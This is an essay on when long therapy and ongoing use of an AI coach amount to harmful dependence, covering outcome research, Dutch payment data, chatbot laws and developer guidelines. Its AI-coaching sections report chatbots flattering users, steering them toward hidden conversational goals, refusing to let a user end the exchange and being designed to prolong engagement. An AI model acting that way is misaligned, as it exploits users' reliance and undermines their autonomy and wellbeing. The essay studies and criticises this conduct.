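Even Mann did not think everyone could finish treatment. He excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder from his because he believed they needed a therapist's involvement indefinitely. He believed the same about the psychological side of some physical illnesses, such as rheumatoid arthritis and severe asthma. These were one clinician's judgments, which he did not test in a trial.

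Stopping maintenance treatment can do harm. In the depression trial by Hollon and colleagues, people who came off medication relapsed more often than those who stayed on it. There is a similar but weaker case for continuing therapy for people who relapse often, because the effects of therapy tend to last longer after it stops than those of medication.

Maintenance treatment is easy to mistake for dependence, because the client looks well and keeps coming. Suppose that people with a history of repeated depression have a 50% chance of relapse in the next year, and that a session every two months cuts this to 30%. Out of ten such clients, five would stay well without the sessions, three would relapse despite them, and two would stay well because of them, but nobody can tell which two. At $150 a session, the year costs $900 for each client and $4,500 for each relapse prevented. That is probably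 good value for an illness that can lead to someone losing a job, even though eight of the ten don't benefit that year.

These clients rely on treatment because of their illness, and the sessions haven't made them less able to cope. Still, a therapist can describe almost any long therapy as maintenance. The description is more believable if the client has a history of relapse and the sessions are far apart and focus on early warning signs. The therapist and client can also test it by lengthening the gap between sessions from two months to three and seeing how the client does. They should be much more cautious about trying this with bipolar disorder, where a relapse can be dangerous.

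### Telling a useful phase from harm

The most serious problem with this view is that it can justify therapy of any length. The psychoanalyst Martin Bergmann writes that early analysts usually blamed resistance when a client broke off treatment. A client who wanted to stay presumably had more to work through, so the analyst had a reason to continue either way. Bergmann adds that psychoanalysts never agreed on how to end treatment, and that Freud himself saw one client, Dorothy Burlingham, daily for many years.

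The theory also benefits therapists financially if they charge by the session, but money probably doesn't fully explain very long treatments. The trainees in Mann's clinic presumably earned the same however long a client stayed, yet treatment there still drifted on for years.

A therapist who calls dependence a phase is predicting that it will pass, and should be able to explain its purpose and what would show that it is passing. The best-supported sign is that the client sees more sources of help besides the therapist. The client should also be doing more outside the sessions, spending more time with other people and making more decisions before discussing them. Her fondness for the therapist is a poor guide, since need for contact rose in the nine-month study but made no difference to how people did.

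Suppose that six months later, the woman who phoned before the August holiday still dreads the therapist's absences and phones before each one. But she has asked a neighbor to drive her to the hospital, told her sister about the therapy, and accepted the new job before mentioning it to the therapist. She has also told him that one of his ideas about her mother was wrong.

Suppose instead that she has stopped phoning, feels calmer and never misses a session. She has also dropped two friends because they don't understand her the way he does, and she nearly lost the job offer by waiting three weeks to ask him about it. Her life outside therapy has shrunk, but a therapist who counted phone calls or asked about her mood would think she was doing better than in the first version.

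Nobody has shown that therapists who watch for these signs get better results, and the signs can mislead. A client who has just lost her father may see fewer people for months, whatever her therapist does. It makes sense to compare her with how she was at the start and to agree on a review date. If her life outside the sessions hasn't widened by then, the therapist changes his approach or starts planning the end of therapy.

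Clients in maintenance treatment need a different standard. A man with bipolar disorder who has seen the same psychiatrist every month for 20 years doesn't have to make a new friend each year to justify the appointments. But if he has lost most of his friends, the psychiatrist should find out whether the illness caused the loss or the appointments have replaced his friendships.

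## Who should decide how long a person uses an AI coach

A therapist is answerable for how long treatment lasts. She sets a review date, and an ethics committee can ask her why a client stayed for six years. An AI coach usually has no review date or ethics committee. The user decides when to stop, and the company's design choices influence that decision.

Suppose a woman started using an AI coach a year ago because she kept losing her temper with her teenage son. They now quarrel much less. She still talks to the coach most evenings, and it drafts nearly all her messages to her sister, which she used to write herself. She pays $20 a month and wants to continue. Some people think that decision is hers alone. Others think the company has roughly the same duties to her as a therapist has to a client, and should ask whether the coaching still helps her.

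### The case for leaving it to the user

Adults rely on many things without asking permission. Most people can't recite their friends' phone numbers any more because their phones store them. They depend on their phones in the strict sense, but almost nobody wants the ability back. The woman may feel the same way about writing to her sister without the coach. A company that told her she'd had enough coaching would be overruling a competent adult about her family and how she spends her evenings.

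Her renewals are also decent evidence that she gets something for her money, since she can cancel in any month and people tend to cancel things that do nothing for them. A therapist's client may stay because leaving would feel rude, but few people keep a subscription for that reason. Her renewals are weaker evidence that she gets what she came for, because people also return to things that don't help them, such as slot machines.

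The benefit test for therapists assumes that a client who leaves can find something better, but often she can't. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 60% of American therapists were taking no new patients, and a reported average wait of 48 days for behavioral health care. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), a psychiatry editorial that is fiercely critical of chatbots, still acknowledges that some of them help. It cites the first randomized trial of a fully generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, which reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did. That is a low bar for a treatment, but it is the right comparison for someone whose only alternative is to wait.

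Mental health apps also fail more often because people leave too early than because they stay too long. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel et al., 2019) measured retention in 93 apps with at least 10,000 installs each. The median app kept 3.9% of its users for 15 days and 3.3% for 30 days. If 1,000 people install a typical app that offers a six-week program, about 967 of them stop using it within a month, before the program ends, so dependence never becomes an issue for them.

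Those drop-out figures predate today's chatbots and describe apps that people open for a single purpose. Someone who already uses a general chatbot for work has no separate app to forget about. The figures are a good reason not to encourage new users to leave a dedicated coaching app, but they provide little evidence about a woman who has talked to her coach for a year.

*Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement With Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (Yardley et al., 2016) defines effective engagement as enough engagement to achieve the intended outcome. Suppose an app treats insomnia in six lessons. A man who finishes the lessons in five weeks, sleeps well and deletes the app has engaged effectively. A man who logs his poor sleep every night for a year but never tries the exercises has not, even though his usage looks far better to the company.

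The idea partly supports the case for user choice, because it explains why an app might reasonably encourage someone to keep going in week two. But it applies only when there is an intended outcome. The woman had one when she signed up, and she reached it months ago. Nobody has asked her what the coaching is for now, so there is no way to tell whether she is using it too much or too little.

### The case for a duty on the company

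The gap in knowledge between the woman and the company is larger than the one between a client and a therapist. She can see only her own conversations. She doesn't know what reward the developers used in training (the score that makes some model behaviors more likely than others) or whether the company chose this version of the coach because more people renewed. The company knows both, and it could compare thousands of users to find out whether people like her do better when they use the coach less.

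In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers revealed only afterwards. Learning about these goals and the profiles Day had kept of them made some participants feel more in control, while others felt disenchanted, as if they had been on puppet strings. Participants had noticed some of the steering during the chats, when persistent follow-up questions sometimes made them feel pushed. They could also leave whenever they liked. The study was about conversational style and involved no hidden commercial goal, so it shows only that people can chat with a system for weeks without knowing what its makers told it to do.

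The company also gains when she renews. The psychiatry editorial argues that AI companies should have to show their products are safe before releasing them, but have instead left it to the public to use them safely. This requirement resembles the stricter of the two burdens of proof for therapists, under which therapy stops unless the benefit is reasonably clear. The editorial also points out that companies can avoid rules on therapy by selling the same conversations as life advice, coaching or support.

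A duty of this kind leaves the judgment to the party with the conflict of interest. A company could define "benefit" as a five-star rating and conclude that everyone benefits. It could also cut off its heaviest users to save money and claim to be protecting their wellbeing. And a company that serves millions of people won't know that one of them talks to her coach every night because her father has just died.

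These problems mostly affect a duty to end the coaching. A duty not to prolong it artificially is much easier to defend, because a company doesn't have to judge anyone's life to leave out streaks, pleading messages when someone says goodbye, and questions meant only to get another reply. People who favor user choice ought to accept this duty, since a choice that the product has manipulated is not entirely the user's own. The remaining dispute is over users who become dependent without such pressure.

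### What people who rely on chatbots report

Vecchione and colleagues studied people in roughly this position, 18 American adults who already used a chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. They recruited the participants through flyers, a TikTok video and community networks, then interviewed all of them. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview, all within six months. Users of specialized mental health chatbots were eligible, but every participant used a general one such as ChatGPT or Claude.

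Most participants started with emails or coursework and only later sought emotional support for personal problems, often without noticing the change. One noticed only after wondering why a conversation with a chatbot was so upsetting. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, including one who could not afford $200 a session or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had friends but didn't want to be the one who was always complaining.

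They said the chatbot was available immediately, listened without judging and helped them put their feelings into words. For most, it filled gaps left by therapists and friends but did not replace either.

Participants also found the chatbot hard to get away from. One told it to stop asking questions, and it replied once more to promise that it wouldn't bother them. Several had given it standing instructions not to flatter them. Diary entries recorded sessions lasting from fifteen minutes to four hours. A man who had built a romantic companion and used it for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back, and thought of his use as an addiction. Another participant said the chatbot encouraged her to dissect every situation when she "probably could have just moved on a lot faster".

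Vecchione and colleagues conclude that continued use is not evidence of trust or acceptance. Their participants knew about the risks and carried on because the alternatives were worse or too expensive, which the researchers call a constrained choice. This weakens the argument from renewals, since someone may renew a subscription despite serious doubts about the service. But it doesn't follow that anyone should take the choice away. Losing a poor option leaves a person worse off if it was the only one she had, and one participant said she wished she had somebody else to talk to but didn't.

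The interviews are good evidence that people can keep doing something with a chatbot while wishing they did less of it. They cannot show how common the experiences people described are, or whether the design of the chatbots caused them. The sample was small, and people who volunteer to discuss their chatbot use are probably more reflective about it than most. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say they began with the view that current AI governance is inadequate. Testing whether engagement-driven design makes people dependent would require experiments.

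### What the law requires

Legislators mostly don't let children decide how long to use a chatbot, but they let adults decide and require companies to give them notices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), American state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

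California's first law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes an AI coach that remembers its users. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it isn't one. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't address dependence. An early draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that clause before passing the bill.

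A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits how long they can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Operators must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, but the audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so parents will not be able to read them.

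New York's companion law covers users of all ages but requires less. Under its *Notifications* section (New York State Senate, 2025), operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours after that. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

Washington and Oregon come closest to banning companies from designing chatbots to foster dependence, though only for minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that operators in Washington must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. They must also remind users that the chatbot is artificial, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. Oregon requires operators to prevent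 chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

New York has now passed the most detailed ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to anyone under 18, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid seeking help. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The list does not name dependence. Its clause on engagement prohibits only outputs that put engagement above the system's safety guardrails, so a company may still pursue engagement within guardrails it writes itself.

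Some of the twelve rules would make it very hard to offer an AI coach to a teenager at all. The system may not use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago. It may not raise the user's emotions unprompted or imply that it has a professional relationship with the user. A coach under those rules can't ask a 16-year-old how Tuesday's exam went, which removes much of what makes such a system easy to get attached to. But without memory of earlier sessions, it also can't detect signs of dependence, such as his asking for help with the same problem every week since March.

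In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued on behalf of a technology trade association that the bill was vague, would discourage AI tools that help young people, and should cover only children under 13. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), said it raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". She has a point, because a coach that tells a boy he handled an argument well may be flattering him or may be right.

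In December 2025, China's internet regulator took a different approach in draft measures on human-like AI services, which covered adults as well as children. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact or induce dependence, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers also had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to. The participant whose chatbot insisted on the last word could have complained under that rule. But the draft also called on providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, which would mean monitoring very private conversations.

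The European Union has no rule specifically on dependence. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. An AI companion that lied to a lonely man to stop him from leaving might break this rule, but a coach that is merely pleasant and always available almost certainly doesn't. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

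| Rule | Design for dependence | Reminders or breaks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No ban | Break reminder every three hours, known minors only |
| New York companion law | No ban | "Not human" notice every three hours, all users |
| Washington's law (2027) | Bans manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship, minors only | "Not human" reminder every three hours, hourly for minors |
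| New York's ban on unsafe features (2027) | Bans twelve features for minors, none of them dependence by name | None |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Bans it as a design goal, all users | Reminder to pause after two hours |
| EU AI Act | Covered only if manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | None |

The woman with the AI coach is an adult, so in Washington or California she would get little more than a notice that her coach isn't human. She already knows that. Vecchione and colleagues, whose study participants also knew, argue that disclosure rules treat a lack of options as if it were a lack of information. Break reminders don't help her much either, because she talks to the coach for perhaps half an hour a night. A three-hour timer can interrupt a very long session, but it will never go off for someone who uses a coach briefly, even every day for a year.

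General consumer law may protect adults more than the chatbot laws do. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. A court would still have to find deception, and a company can keep people using its product for a long time without deceiving them.

### What developers and professional bodies have published

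Because so little law covers adults, much depends on the rules that AI companies write for their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties to its public rules, the Model Spec. Under that section, the assistant should support people's connections with others, even when they treat it as a companion, and avoid language or behavior that could add to isolation or emotional reliance.

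In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The constitution tells Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and people return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just write it for them. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. When people come for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other support too.

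Neither document tells a model to end the coaching, but the two would probably lead to slightly different advice for the woman. OpenAI's section is about isolation and emotional reliance, so a model that follows it might draft the message and suggest that she phone her sister. The advice under Anthropic's document depends largely on whether she has ever said that she would like to write her own messages again.

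Both documents also cover only what the model says in a conversation. She may stay because of a notification at 9 p.m. or a discount when she tries to cancel, and the product team decides on both. No outside body enforces either document, and users can't check whether training followed it. Vecchione and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. The company then acknowledged that it had not treated the problem as a reason to block the launch. This happened before the new section existed, but it shows that a company can know about a risk and release the model anyway.

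Professional bodies ask for more but have less power to enforce it. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. The association warned people not to treat these products as a substitute for a qualified professional, and called for safeguards against dependence and unhealthy relationships with them. It can discipline a psychologist who breaks its ethics code, but its advisory doesn't bind software companies.

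The International Coaching Federation modeled its *AI Coaching Standards* on the competencies it expects of human coaches, which include supporting the client's autonomy in choosing goals and actions. The standards are voluntary. Like the federation's ethics code, they focus on the value a client gets, and the woman would say she gets a lot of value.

### A wish now or a wish on reflection

People on both sides can agree about many users. If the company misleads a user into staying, her wish to stay counts for little. If she has thought about what she is giving up and is glad to lose it, as many people are glad not to memorize phone numbers, she should be left alone. The two sides disagree about a user who wants to continue tonight but would prefer, if she thought about it, not to need the coach.

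The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in 1971. A person can want something and also want not to want it, like a smoker who reaches for a cigarette and wishes he didn't crave it. The participant who thought she could have moved on faster without the chatbot was in a similar position. On the user-choice view, she is an adult with ordinary mixed feelings, and her decision to open the app is what counts. On the other view, her considered judgment has more authority than what she does late at night, and a coach that serves only her wish in that moment isn't really acting in her interest.

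Under the second view, it is hard to find out what someone would endorse. If the company guesses, it can choose whatever answer suits it. It is safer to ask the user at a calm moment and show her the relevant facts, such as that the coach now drafts nine in ten of her messages to her sister. Even then, her answer depends on what alternatives she has. The participant who wished she had a person to talk to had nobody, so she might well endorse using the chatbot and still regret being in that situation.

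Suppose the woman is asked in January and says she wants to write to her sister without help by the summer. One evening in June she is tired and asks the coach for another message. If her present wish settles the matter, the coach writes it. If her considered wish has more authority, the coach first reminds her of what she said in January and offers to comment on a draft she writes herself. She may reply that she has changed her mind. Someone who believes in user choice would take her at her word, while someone who doesn't would want to know whether she has really reconsidered or is just tired, and the coach may not be able to tell.

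## Whether longer therapy helps and whether payment prolongs it

The idea that an AI company should check whether its coaching still helps comes from the benefit test in therapy. That test works in therapy only if therapists can tell when further sessions have stopped helping and then end treatment, even though they lose income. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly using records from ordinary clinics.

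### How much each further session adds

In 1986 Kenneth Howard and three colleagues pooled 15 studies with 2,431 clients and estimated what share had improved after a given number of sessions. The share was 30% after two sessions, 41% after four, 53% after eight and about 75% after 26. Each doubling of the number of sessions added roughly 12 percentage points, so each further session helped a little less than the one before. Researchers call this the dose-effect model, where the "dose" is the number of sessions.

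If everyone follows this curve, a clinic can use it to decide how long treatment should last, because at some point another session would help someone on the waiting list more than the current patient. According to the literature review *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*, Howard and colleagues thought their figures could guide clinics that set time limits, but they did not think 26 sessions was the most anyone could benefit from.

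But a client who feels well after five sessions tends to leave, while one who still feels terrible tends to stay, so a curve that averages over both may not describe either.

### People who leave when they have improved enough

In 1996 Michael Barkham and colleagues proposed a rival account, the good-enough level model, in which clients improve at different speeds and leave once they have improved enough for their own purposes. A long therapy is then a sign that the client is improving slowly, and it doesn't necessarily bring a better result than someone else would get from a short one.

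Both models can produce the same average curve. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many points three clients have gained on a wellbeing scale. Under the dose-effect model, all three follow the same flattening curve. Under the good-enough level model, each client improves at her own steady pace until she has gained 18 points, then leaves and keeps the gain.

| Points gained (invented numbers) | By session 4 | By session 8 | By session 12 |
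|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-effect: Ana, Beth and Carol each | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| Good-enough level: Ana | 18, leaves | 18 | 18 |
| Good-enough level: Beth | 9 | 18, leaves | 18 |
| Good-enough level: Carol | 6 | 12 | 18, leaves |
| Average under either model | 11 | 16 | 18 |

A researcher could not tell from the averages alone which model was right. The average rises by only 2 points between sessions 8 and 12, so a clinic manager might reasonably decide that eight sessions are enough. Every client would then miss out on 2 points of improvement under the dose-effect model, whereas under the good-enough level model Ana and Beth would lose nothing and Carol would miss out on 6 points, a third of her recovery.

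In *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (2006), Barkham, Connell and colleagues studied 1,868 clients who had one to 12 sessions and a planned ending. They counted clients as recovered if they had improved by more than measurement error could explain and ended with a score in the normal range. Clients who had more sessions were no more likely to recover and, if anything, were less likely to, as one would expect if clients who improved quickly had already left.

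An earlier trial by Barkham's group complicates this. The researchers randomly assigned clients, most of them depressed, to eight or 16 sessions. By session 8, the clients assigned eight sessions had improved faster on a depression questionnaire than those assigned 16. Clients did not choose the length of their treatment, so the difference cannot be explained by quick improvers choosing a shorter one. Perhaps people work faster when they know the end is near, as Mann hoped they would in his 12-session therapy. The difference did not appear on a measure of problems with other people, which may take longer to change.

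### What the reviews found

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021) reviewed 15 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature*. In all nine studies that compared how fast clients improved, those who had fewer sessions improved faster. This supports the good-enough level model, though Barkham was reviewing his own theory.

Whether longer therapies had better results depended on which clients the researchers counted. In three studies limited to planned endings, recovery was less common after longer therapies (a correlation of -0.63). In two studies that included people who dropped out, recovery was more common after longer ones (0.47). Clients who quit early without improving lower the recovery rate for short therapies. If researchers leave them out, most of the remaining short therapies ended because the client was well.

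These correlations also look stronger than they are, because most compare the recovery rates of whole groups, which hides the variation between people. In one of the reviewed studies, which covered 17,490 clients at an American university, the correlation between each client's number of sessions and improvement was 0.008, which is practically zero.

Bone and colleagues concluded that clients improve at different speeds but within limits, and most who improve do so in fewer than 20 sessions. Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, reached a similar view from 26 studies of routine care. They put the useful length of treatment at 4 to 26 sessions, depending on the clients and how researchers measured improvement. They recommend formally reviewing progress at session 8.

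Neither review shows that the sessions caused the improvement. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025) points out that routine records contain no comparison group, and some clients would have recovered with time alone. Many of the clinics also limited the number of sessions, which left few clients with the chance to improve at session 40. For severe and long-lasting illness, there is too little evidence to support any particular number of sessions, and these figures do not justify cutting off maintenance treatment.

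Comparisons of controlled trials also give little evidence that more sessions help more. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes an earlier meta-analysis by the same research group, in which treatments with more sessions worked only slightly better, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for other features of the trials. Two sessions a week worked better than one when the total number of sessions was the same, but *Long term dosage effects of psychodynamic and schema therapy in depressed patients* cites a newer meta-analysis that found no such advantage after adjustment. A Canadian guideline on depression, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, recommends 12 to 16 sessions for most people.

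### The chances after 24 sessions

The benefit test mostly matters for clients who have passed these averages without improving. In *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission*, Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2026) followed 7,161 adults with depression for up to 48 sessions. All were clients of an American teletherapy company that employed some of the researchers. About 68% halved their symptom score, typically by session 6. Of those who did, 82% had done so by session 12 and about 96% by session 24.

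About one in four clients who were still in therapy without a response after session 24 went on to respond. Most clients had left by then, so this group had only 778 people, and the remaining 4% of responses came from roughly 200 of them. A client who hasn't responded by session 24 therefore has a much better than 4% chance of doing so.

A one-in-four chance of benefit is close to the point at which a psychologist would have to end therapy, if "reasonably clear" means 75% sure that the client won't benefit. The figure is probably too high, since Forand and colleagues counted the first time a score halved, whether or not it stayed down, and some of these people would have improved without therapy. But a client can also benefit without her score halving.

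The researchers also tried to predict which of the 778 would respond. How symptoms had changed early in treatment helped predict this, but diagnosis, chronic pain and other facts known at the start no longer did. The woman whose score stayed near 16 for 40 sessions had shown almost no early change, so her chances of responding were probably worse than one in four.

Most clients never get near this point. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* reports that Hansen, Lambert and Forman found that clients in routine care had an average of five sessions and only 20% improved. A typical client is much more likely to get too little therapy than too much.

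### How a therapist can notice that treatment has stalled

Because routine outcome monitoring measures a client's symptoms or functioning at regular intervals, it can show a therapist whether that particular client is improving, which an average across clients can't.

The therapist first needs a baseline. *Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied 413 clients at a German clinic who filled in an 11-question checklist of depressive and anxious symptoms before every session, so each client's first score is the baseline.

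Software then estimates a client's expected course from the records of earlier clients who started with similar scores. In an invented example, clients who began at 16 had typically fallen to 11 by session 8, and only one in ten still scored above 15. A new client who starts at 16 and still scores 16 at session 8 is outside the expected range, so the software alerts the therapist that she is "not on track".

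The alert is a reason to find out what is wrong, and it doesn't by itself mean that therapy should end. The therapist shows the client the scores and discusses common obstacles, such as low motivation, a poor working relationship or a lack of support from friends and family. The therapist may change the method or bring in a doctor, then check whether the scores improve. With this system, the woman who had 40 sessions would have had this conversation with her therapist at session 8, before another 32 sessions that cost $4,800.

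Without such a system, therapists are bad at noticing when clients get worse. According to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict the outcomes of 550 clients. The therapists expected three to deteriorate, and 40 did. A therapist can make this mistake for years without noticing, because someone who predicted that none of these clients would get worse would have been right about 93% of them.

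Monitoring clients' progress helps modestly. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* summarizes a meta-analysis by Lambert and Shimokawa of nine randomized trials of two monitoring systems, one of which Lambert developed. Clients whose therapists received feedback did better by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, a small effect. Lambert and Shimokawa concluded that feedback could halve the number of clients who deteriorate. Since 5% to 10% of adults deteriorate in routine care, that would mean about three to five fewer in every hundred. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy* describes a later, larger meta-analysis that also found a small effect on symptoms, and 20% less dropout.

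A small average effect makes sense, since most of the benefit goes to clients who are off track, and a therapist whose client is doing well learns little from a chart. These results are much less informative about clients who neither improve nor get worse. According to *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, 56% of clients in studies of routine care showed no reliable change and 8% deteriorated. A therapist who sees flat scores still has to decide whether to act on them, and may have reasons not to.

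### A Dutch fee that rose in steps

Therapists may continue therapy partly because they are paid for it. This is hard to prove, since clients who stay longer may simply be more ill. In 2008 the Netherlands changed how it paid some therapists, which gave economists an unusually good way to test it.

Self-employed therapists, who provided about 10% of specialist treatment, began to earn a single fee for each client's course of treatment. The fee rose only when total treatment time reached 250, 800, 1,800, 3,000 or 6,000 minutes. For treating depression, a therapist earned €3,703 for 2,900 minutes and €6,374 for 3,000 minutes, so the last 100 minutes added €2,671. The rest of the treatment took place in large institutions that had annual budgets and salaried staff. They recorded their minutes in the same way, but their pay did not depend on these thresholds.

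Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2014), in *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care*, compared institutions with self-employed therapists using 1.4 million treatments from 2008 to 2010. In the institutions, the distribution of treatment lengths was smooth. Among self-employed therapists, few treatments ended just before a threshold and many ended just after one. Recovery from depression isn't tied to a threshold such as 800 minutes, and the institutions treated the same illnesses without this clustering, so the fee schedule is by far the best explanation.

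The researchers then estimated how treatment lengths would have been distributed without the thresholds. Self-employed therapists had moved about 11% to 13% of treatments past a threshold, most of them past 800 minutes. They prolonged these treatments by about 200 minutes on average, or three to four sessions. This raised costs by 7% to 8%, or 7% to 9% in the 2015 journal version.

The same fee also gave therapists a reason to end treatment, because an extra session between two thresholds took an hour and earned them nothing. When Douven and colleagues set the clustering aside and compared clients with similar diagnoses and severity, treatment by self-employed therapists was mostly about 2% to 6% shorter than in the institutions. They call this an efficiency effect but acknowledge that some clients may have received too little care. The fee might therefore prolong treatment unnecessarily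 for a client at 700 minutes and end it too soon for one at 900.

The study has two limits. First, therapists recorded their own minutes, so they may have reported some of the extra time without providing it. Second, the study examined a sudden jump in pay, whereas most private therapists charge by the session and so have a steady reason to continue. The Dutch therapists had also earned a fee per visit before 2008, but the researchers had no data from that time. They showed that payment affects when therapists end treatment, but they did not measure how much an ordinary per-session fee prolongs it.

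### Payment that cuts treatment short

Two older American studies, which Douven and colleagues summarize, are closer to the ordinary case. Jennison and Ellis (1987) found that visits per therapist rose by 18% in a group practice that switched from salaries to a fee for each visit. Some of the increase may have come from therapists seeing more clients rather than keeping them longer. Rosenthal (2000) studied the opposite change and found that therapists who no longer earned a fee for each visit provided 20% to 25% fewer visits than those who still did.

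We can't determine the right number of visits from either study. The visits that no longer took place in Rosenthal's study may have been useless, or clients may have needed them.

A single fixed fee for each client, whatever the length of treatment, gives therapists the strongest reason to stop early. A therapist who receives $1,500 per client earns $300 a session if she finishes in five sessions and $75 if she takes 20. She also earns more by accepting people who will probably recover quickly, so a man with his fifth episode of depression may struggle to find a therapist. Douven and colleagues warn of both problems. Their first suggestion for reducing needlessly long treatment is more modest. They would move the 800-minute threshold to 500 minutes, where fewer treatments fall just short of it.

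Clients have a harder time noticing that therapy was too short than that it was too long. A client who leaves after five sessions feeling a little better won't find out that she would have recovered by session 12. The duty not to abandon clients protects her if someone recognizes that she still needs care, but the benefit test doesn't, because it only limits when therapy may continue.

### Salaried therapists also prolong treatment

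Salaried therapists earn the same whether a client stays or leaves, but they may still prolong treatment when they have time to fill. *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2021) examines what happened when the Dutch government reduced insurance coverage for mental health care in 2012 and 2013 and made clients pay more of the cost. The number of treatments fell by about 20%, which left salaried therapists in institutions with more time for each remaining client. They treated similar clients about 8% longer than before, and those clients improved no more than earlier ones had.

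The researchers think these therapists felt short of time and believed longer treatment would help. The institutions might also have wanted to protect their budgets, but institutions that lost more clients did not lengthen treatment more. Self-employed therapists, who had lost income, lengthened treatment by only about 2%. The self-employed therapists who cared most about money were already stopping just past a payment threshold. A therapist who stopped at 800 minutes would have had to continue to 1,800 to earn more.

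This evidence is weaker than the clustering, because the researchers had no control group and had to compare treatment lengths with the earlier trend. They measured success only by therapists' ratings of how well their clients were functioning, which may have missed some gains. But those ratings did not rise, even though therapists who believed in the extra sessions had good reason to rate the results generously.

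Therapists also differ a great deal. In *Do extrinsically motivated mental health care providers have better treatment outcomes?* (2016), Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier used the fee thresholds to measure how strongly each therapist responded to money. In the later published results, therapists who ignored the thresholds treated clients for less time and reported better outcomes. These therapists may also have been more skilled, or more optimistic about their own work. A client choosing a therapist cannot tell whether that therapist ignores the thresholds.

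### Whether therapists can apply the benefit test alone

Money is only one reason therapists continue therapy without progress. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* lists several others. Clients feel supported or fear getting worse, and therapists don't want to disappoint them, hope for the best possible result, or don't want to admit that treatment isn't working. Most of these motives are decent, and a ban on keeping clients solely for money doesn't cover any of them.

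If each session helps a little less than the last, therapy has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. A therapist who is 50 minutes short of a threshold can sincerely believe that another session would help, and may be right, so the therapist's sincerity is a poor safeguard against continuing too long.

The clustering in the Dutch data became visible only when researchers put hundreds of thousands of treatments together, because a single treatment that ends at 810 minutes looks normal. Dutch insurers could not have seen it either, because until 2014 therapists told them only which two thresholds a treatment fell between. To find out whether therapists apply the benefit test honestly, someone outside the therapy has to compare the length, cost and results of many treatments.

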